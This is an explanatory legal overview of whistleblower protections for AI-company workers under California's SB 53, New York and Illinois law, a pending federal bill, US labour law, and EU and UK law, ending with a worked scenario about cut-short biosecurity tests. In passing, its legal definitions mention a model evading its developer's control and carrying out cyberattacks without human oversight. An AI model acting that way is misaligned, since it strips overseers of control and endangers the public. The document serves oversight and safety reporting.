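No single federal law protects all whistleblowers, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. Laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects staff at listed companies who report fraud against investors. An engineer might use it if her company told investors it had finished safety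 tests that it had skipped, but the act would do little for her if the company had just chosen to test less.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government about it. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected him.

This section is general information, not legal advice. A worker's legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is, and exactly what she said and to whom.

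### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Those duties matter to workers because California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at the company who can investigate it. SB 53 made more things illegal, so employees have more to report. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, any employee can now report that a large developer has broken its framework or made a seriously misleading statement about catastrophic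 risk, or that the employee's own company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident on time.

This is probably the most useful part of the law for a worker who wants a release delayed. If the framework requires a test and managers skip it, she can report a violation without having to show that the model would kill anyone. She has a much weaker basis for a report if the framework is vague, or if the company made the broken promise only in another document, such as OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

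SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, justified this protection by saying that the models are complex and opaque and that regulators have little oversight of how companies develop them. But the final law limits the protection in several ways.

The employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. These incidents include losing control of a model, resulting in injury, and the theft of a model's weights that leads to harm. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. A broad reading would also cover anyone in information security, but a court could limit the definition to the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

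The danger must also be very large. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
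- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many reasons to delay a launch. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers does not qualify if the criminal is directing it, however many patients might die. LawAI points out that a model could also threaten hundreds of people at different times and fall outside the definition, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. To be protected, the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack would have needed reasonable cause to believe the danger could reach $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties.

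SB 53 protects a covered employee if she tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not explicitly protect disclosures to journalists, even in an emergency. It also does not list outside safety researchers as protected recipients, so it may offer little to someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

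A report to the attorney general may not delay a release. LawAI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, the office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, so it may be able to understand the report.

#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give each person who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report.

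An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

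The rules on proof are more generous, according to the text of the employment section on FindLaw. An employee who sues must show that, more likely than not, her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps a critic who did break a rule, because the company must show convincingly that it would have fired a popular colleague for the same thing.

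A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation before the case ends. It has to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees, and its order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her reasonable legal fees. The state can fine the company only up to $10,000 for each violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI reasonably doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, so private lawsuits have to provide most of the deterrent.

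Contractors generally get none of these protections. This is a serious omission, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places safety duties on frontier developers. The governor's negotiators weakened it before she signed it in December 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*. The version the legislature had passed contained no whistleblower section like California's, so a New York worker would look first to the state's general law.

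That law is broader than SB 53. According to the business journal CNYBJ, it protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a substantial and specific danger to the public, and it protects independent contractors in the same way. It sets no minimum of 50 casualties. Workers generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

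Illinois has a rule similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a practice they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public.

Illinois also has a new frontier AI law, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The whistleblower section of the law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's, including the definition of a covered employee, the threshold of harm and the kind of anonymous channel with monthly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the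 bodies that can receive a report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish and follow a framework until a year later.

The Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations. An employee who suffers retaliation would need to rely on the general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to protect anyone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The new clause specifies no recipient for the disclosure, whereas the first three clauses of the same section list recipients such as government agencies and supervisors. A lawyer could therefore argue that the new clause also covers a disclosure to a newspaper, but relying on that argument would be risky until a court has ruled on it.

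### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate with senators from both parties in May 2025. The bill would close much of the main gap in existing law by protecting workers who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a weakness that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system.

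The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem, but the bill does not list journalists.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

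Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

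Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but think it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to borrow more from other federal whistleblower laws. Their model is finance, where regulators eventually acted against the tactics companies used to buy silence.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on that point. Under the bill, a worker could ignore a contract that barred her from going to Congress, but a company would face no penalty for asking her to sign one. California forbids frontier developers from making such contracts at all. This matters because an unenforceable gagging clause can still keep people quiet if they believe it is enforceable. The bill also doesn't require an anonymous internal channel.

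According to Legal 500, it offers no reward for reporting either, whereas the US financial regulator may pay people who report securities fraud. A reward might persuade someone to report despite standing to lose years of unvested shares, but it would also attract weaker reports. The 180 days would also be a long wait for an engineer who lost her job in the week of a launch.

### Federal proposals to replace state laws

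While the whistleblower bill is pending, Congress is considering other bills that could remove some of the state protections through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

President Trump first tried a different method, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

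In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would place a three-year suspension on state laws about how companies develop AI models, and federal law would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and pass audits twice a year. The draft also included its own whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the suspension. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

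Its authors later split it into 11 bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since been rewriting the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which probably improves her version's prospects.

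Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill in September. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

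Anthropic's private draft, which became public in late 2026, would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also lists the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but that clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law. As written, the draft would let states keep that power, though Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take it away.

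Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but described the problem as one of communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section so that states could set standards for outside evaluators and regulate kill switches. Wiblin, a critic of the draft, finds it understandable that Anthropic would not want to give federal officials wide discretion over its models after its disputes with the Trump administration. This motive explains the tight limits on federal power better than it explains the limits on the states.

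A federal law could weaken whistleblowers' protection without mentioning them. If Congress cancelled California's duty to publish and follow a framework, employees would keep their right to report violations, but failing to publish or follow a framework would no longer count as one. To be protected, they would have to prove a catastrophic danger. A federal law with equally strict duties would do much less harm, because California's general whistleblower law also protects people who report breaches of federal law.

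### Acting together under US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over their conditions of work, whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. A company may not punish employees for it, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can order reinstatement and back pay. Employees have six months to file a charge.

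The Supreme Court read the Act broadly in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). On a bitterly cold day in Baltimore, seven machinists walked out of a shop whose furnace had broken down. They had no union and had made no formal demand, and company rules forbade them to leave without permission. The company fired them. The Court ruled that the Act protected the walkout, whether or not leaving was wise.

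*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended this beyond disputes with an employer. Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that urged readers to oppose an anti-union measure in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court held that employees may seek to improve their lot through legislators and other outside channels, but warned that some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected.

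The National Labor Relations Act may well not protect workers in a dispute about an AI release, because the dispute may have too weak a connection to their working conditions. Engineers who object together to 80-hour weeks before a launch are clearly talking about working conditions. If they object because the model might help terrorists, they are trying to protect the public, and the Act wasn't written for that. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the Act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a New York nursing home, because they were acting for the residents and not for themselves. They might have won if they had complained about having to work in the heat.

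Workers worried about a launch can often honestly connect their concerns to their own jobs. They may be short of staff, or have to sign off on results they consider incomplete and take the blame if something goes wrong. The petition should include this connection, because a lawyer will find it hard to add afterwards.

The third Supreme Court case, usually called *Jefferson Standard* (1953), shows the risk of attacking an employer's product. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that criticised the station's programmes and accused it of treating Charlotte as a "second-class" city. The leaflets did not mention the dispute. The Court upheld the station's decision to fire the technicians for disloyalty.

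Workers who criticize their employer's product can lose legal protection even if they mention their labor dispute. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the firing of six Jimmy John's workers who had campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' sandwiches. The posters explained the workers' grievance, but the court thought they did too much damage to the product. Engineers who tell the public that their company's model is dangerous run a similar risk.

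The Act also doesn't protect employees who act purely alone. In the *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, the Board declined to protect a truck driver who, acting by himself, had refused to drive a vehicle with bad brakes and reported it to the authorities. An employee has a stronger claim to protection if she speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her.

The Act does not protect supervisors or independent contractors. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, after foremen had begun to form unions, because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who manage for them. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their authority, not their job title. Someone who uses her own judgement to hire or discipline people or assign them work, or whose recommendations on such things carry weight, is probably a supervisor. Many technical leads at AI companies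 may be close to meeting this definition, and they are often the people who know most about a rushed release.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act.

The Directive still protects only reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act makes more rushed releases unlawful. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer could argue that four days of tests did not meet that duty, even if her company's own rules set no minimum testing time. To be protected, she needs reasonable grounds to believe her report is true.

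The Directive also covers more people than SB 53. It extends to contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and to relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. LawAI thinks SB 53's omission of family members deters people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

A company with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The worker can go straight to a regulator instead. She can go to the press if she has told a regulator and it has not acted in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If the company then harms her, it must prove that it did so for another reason.

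The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions through it. A complaint about a bank's chatbot would normally go to a national authority. Someone employed in San Francisco could also send the AI Office a tip, but European law might not protect her if her American employer fired her.

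### The United Kingdom

British law, which matters to Google DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who raise safety concerns more broadly than most American law does. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. She must reasonably believe both that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum number of casualties, and it voids any contract term that would stop her from making such a report.

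A worker in Britain can take a concern to her employer or a lawyer. She can also tell a regulator on an official list if the problem falls within its remit and she reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she has to find one whose remit covers her concern. The Information Commissioner could look at a leak of private data, but it is less clear who would deal with a model that helps people make weapons.

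The rules for talking to a journalist are stricter. The disclosure must be reasonable, and the worker must not make it for personal gain. Usually she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions when the problem is exceptionally serious.

If an employer dismisses a worker for a protected report, an employment tribunal can award her compensation without an upper limit. She can also ask the tribunal to keep her pay going until the hearing, but must apply within seven days of the dismissal.

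### One engineer and four conversations

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. She is an employee and not a supervisor. The company's published framework calls for ten working days of expert tests, but managers stop the tests after four days so they can launch on Friday. The results so far suggest the model could give a novice dangerous help. She tells her manager, then her colleagues, then a regulator and finally a reporter.

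The table shows whether the law would protect each conversation if she worked in California (first two columns), the EU or the UK.

| Whom she tells | California law, including SB 53 | US labour law | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, about the broken framework or a catastrophic danger | Only if she speaks with or for colleagues about working conditions | Yes, most safely through the formal channel | Yes, if she reasonably believes people are in danger |
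| Her colleagues | Only those with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes, if they discuss acting together over working conditions; doubtful if they discuss only public danger | Generally no, unless they run the reporting channel | Generally no, unless they receive reports for the employer |
| A regulator | Yes, including the attorney general | Only as part of group action over working conditions | Yes, including the AI Office | Yes, if it is on the official list and the problem is within its remit |
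| A reporter | No explicit protection | Perhaps, if the group links it to a labour dispute and does not attack the product | Only if a regulator failed to act, or the danger is imminent or obvious | Only under strict conditions |

The federal whistleblower bill would protect a worker who raises concerns with a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, but not one who takes them to a reporter.

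If the framework promised only "appropriate" tests, it would be much harder for her to show that the company broke California law. She would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk, which is plausible if it could help someone make biological weapons but not if it is a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The same change would make little difference in Britain, because she could still report the danger itself.

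In all four conversations, the law limits what the company may do to her afterwards, but it does not postpone Friday's launch. Only the company, or an authority with the power to stop the launch, can postpone it.

An engineer working on a less dangerous product may have clearer protection. If a bank's new chatbot charges customers twice, the bank may be breaking consumer finance law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 protects employees who report this to their employer or the government, and they don't have to show that the chatbot could injure anyone.
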